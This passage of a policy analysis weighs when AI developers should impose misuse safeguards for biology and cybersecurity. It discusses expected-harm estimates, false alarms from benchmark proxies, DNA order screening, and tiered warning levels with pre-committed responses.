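Early action can be justified even if a developer thinks its model is probably not dangerous. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the model meets GovAI's two conditions. If meeting them would add $53 billion to $105 billion of harm a year, the expected harm is about $5 billion to $10 billion a year. Attackers could often switch to another model, so suppose the developer's safeguards would prevent only a tenth of that harm. The safeguards would still be worth $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. If the number of people who would try is a tenth of what GovAI assumes, that value falls to $50 million to $100 million a year, and expensive safeguards might no longer be justified.

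The argument against acting on weak proxies is that they produce many false alarms. Models passed expert level on VCT months before the Active Site trial found that similar models gave novices no clear advantage on the full laboratory sequence. Safeguards based on the written test would have restricted students and working biologists while preventing little novice misuse at that time. In cybersecurity, restrictions can also weaken security, and CSIS warns against restricting capable models so heavily that defenders cannot use them. It reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the July 2026 break-in in hours instead of days.

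The effect of safeguards is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert thought safeguards could reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. But the estimate assumed that the most capable models stayed closed, that users could not easily get around their safeguards, and that the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. Open models now score close to the best closed ones on several biology benchmarks, so one developer's restrictions would achieve much less than the survey suggests. Checks by DNA suppliers would still work whichever model an attacker used.

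CSIS therefore recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening. If a model helps people design DNA orders, better screening of orders addresses the problem more directly than refusing general biology questions. For this to work, evaluators must also report which barrier has weakened and for whom, since developers cannot tell from a single overall score which safeguard to use.

### Warning levels below the threshold

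One way to act early while limiting the downsides is to keep the highest thresholds and add intermediate warning levels below them. Each level would depend on a measurement at a bottleneck step, such as how long novices take to complete it or how much a person has to correct the model's work. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level, which would leave it less room to explain away an inconvenient result and let outsiders check whether it had kept the commitment.

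For example, a warning level tied to novices' early progress in RAND's cyber trial could have prompted a developer to test agents sooner.

In the Active Site trial, a level based on how soon novices succeeded at cell culture might have triggered a response even though most participants still failed at molecular cloning. To avoid this, developers would have to identify the bottleneck in advance, but the cloning result surprised even the people who planned the trial.

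Developers should therefore match their response to the strength of the evidence. If a benchmark score rises, they could run a new test of the bottleneck step and monitor use more closely, which would have little effect on ordinary users. If there is clear uplift at that step, they could restrict only the kind of help involved. They could reserve the most restrictive measures, such as withholding a model, for uplift across several linked steps or a demonstrated attack on a realistic target. Open releases need a stricter rule, because the developer cannot add restrictions later.
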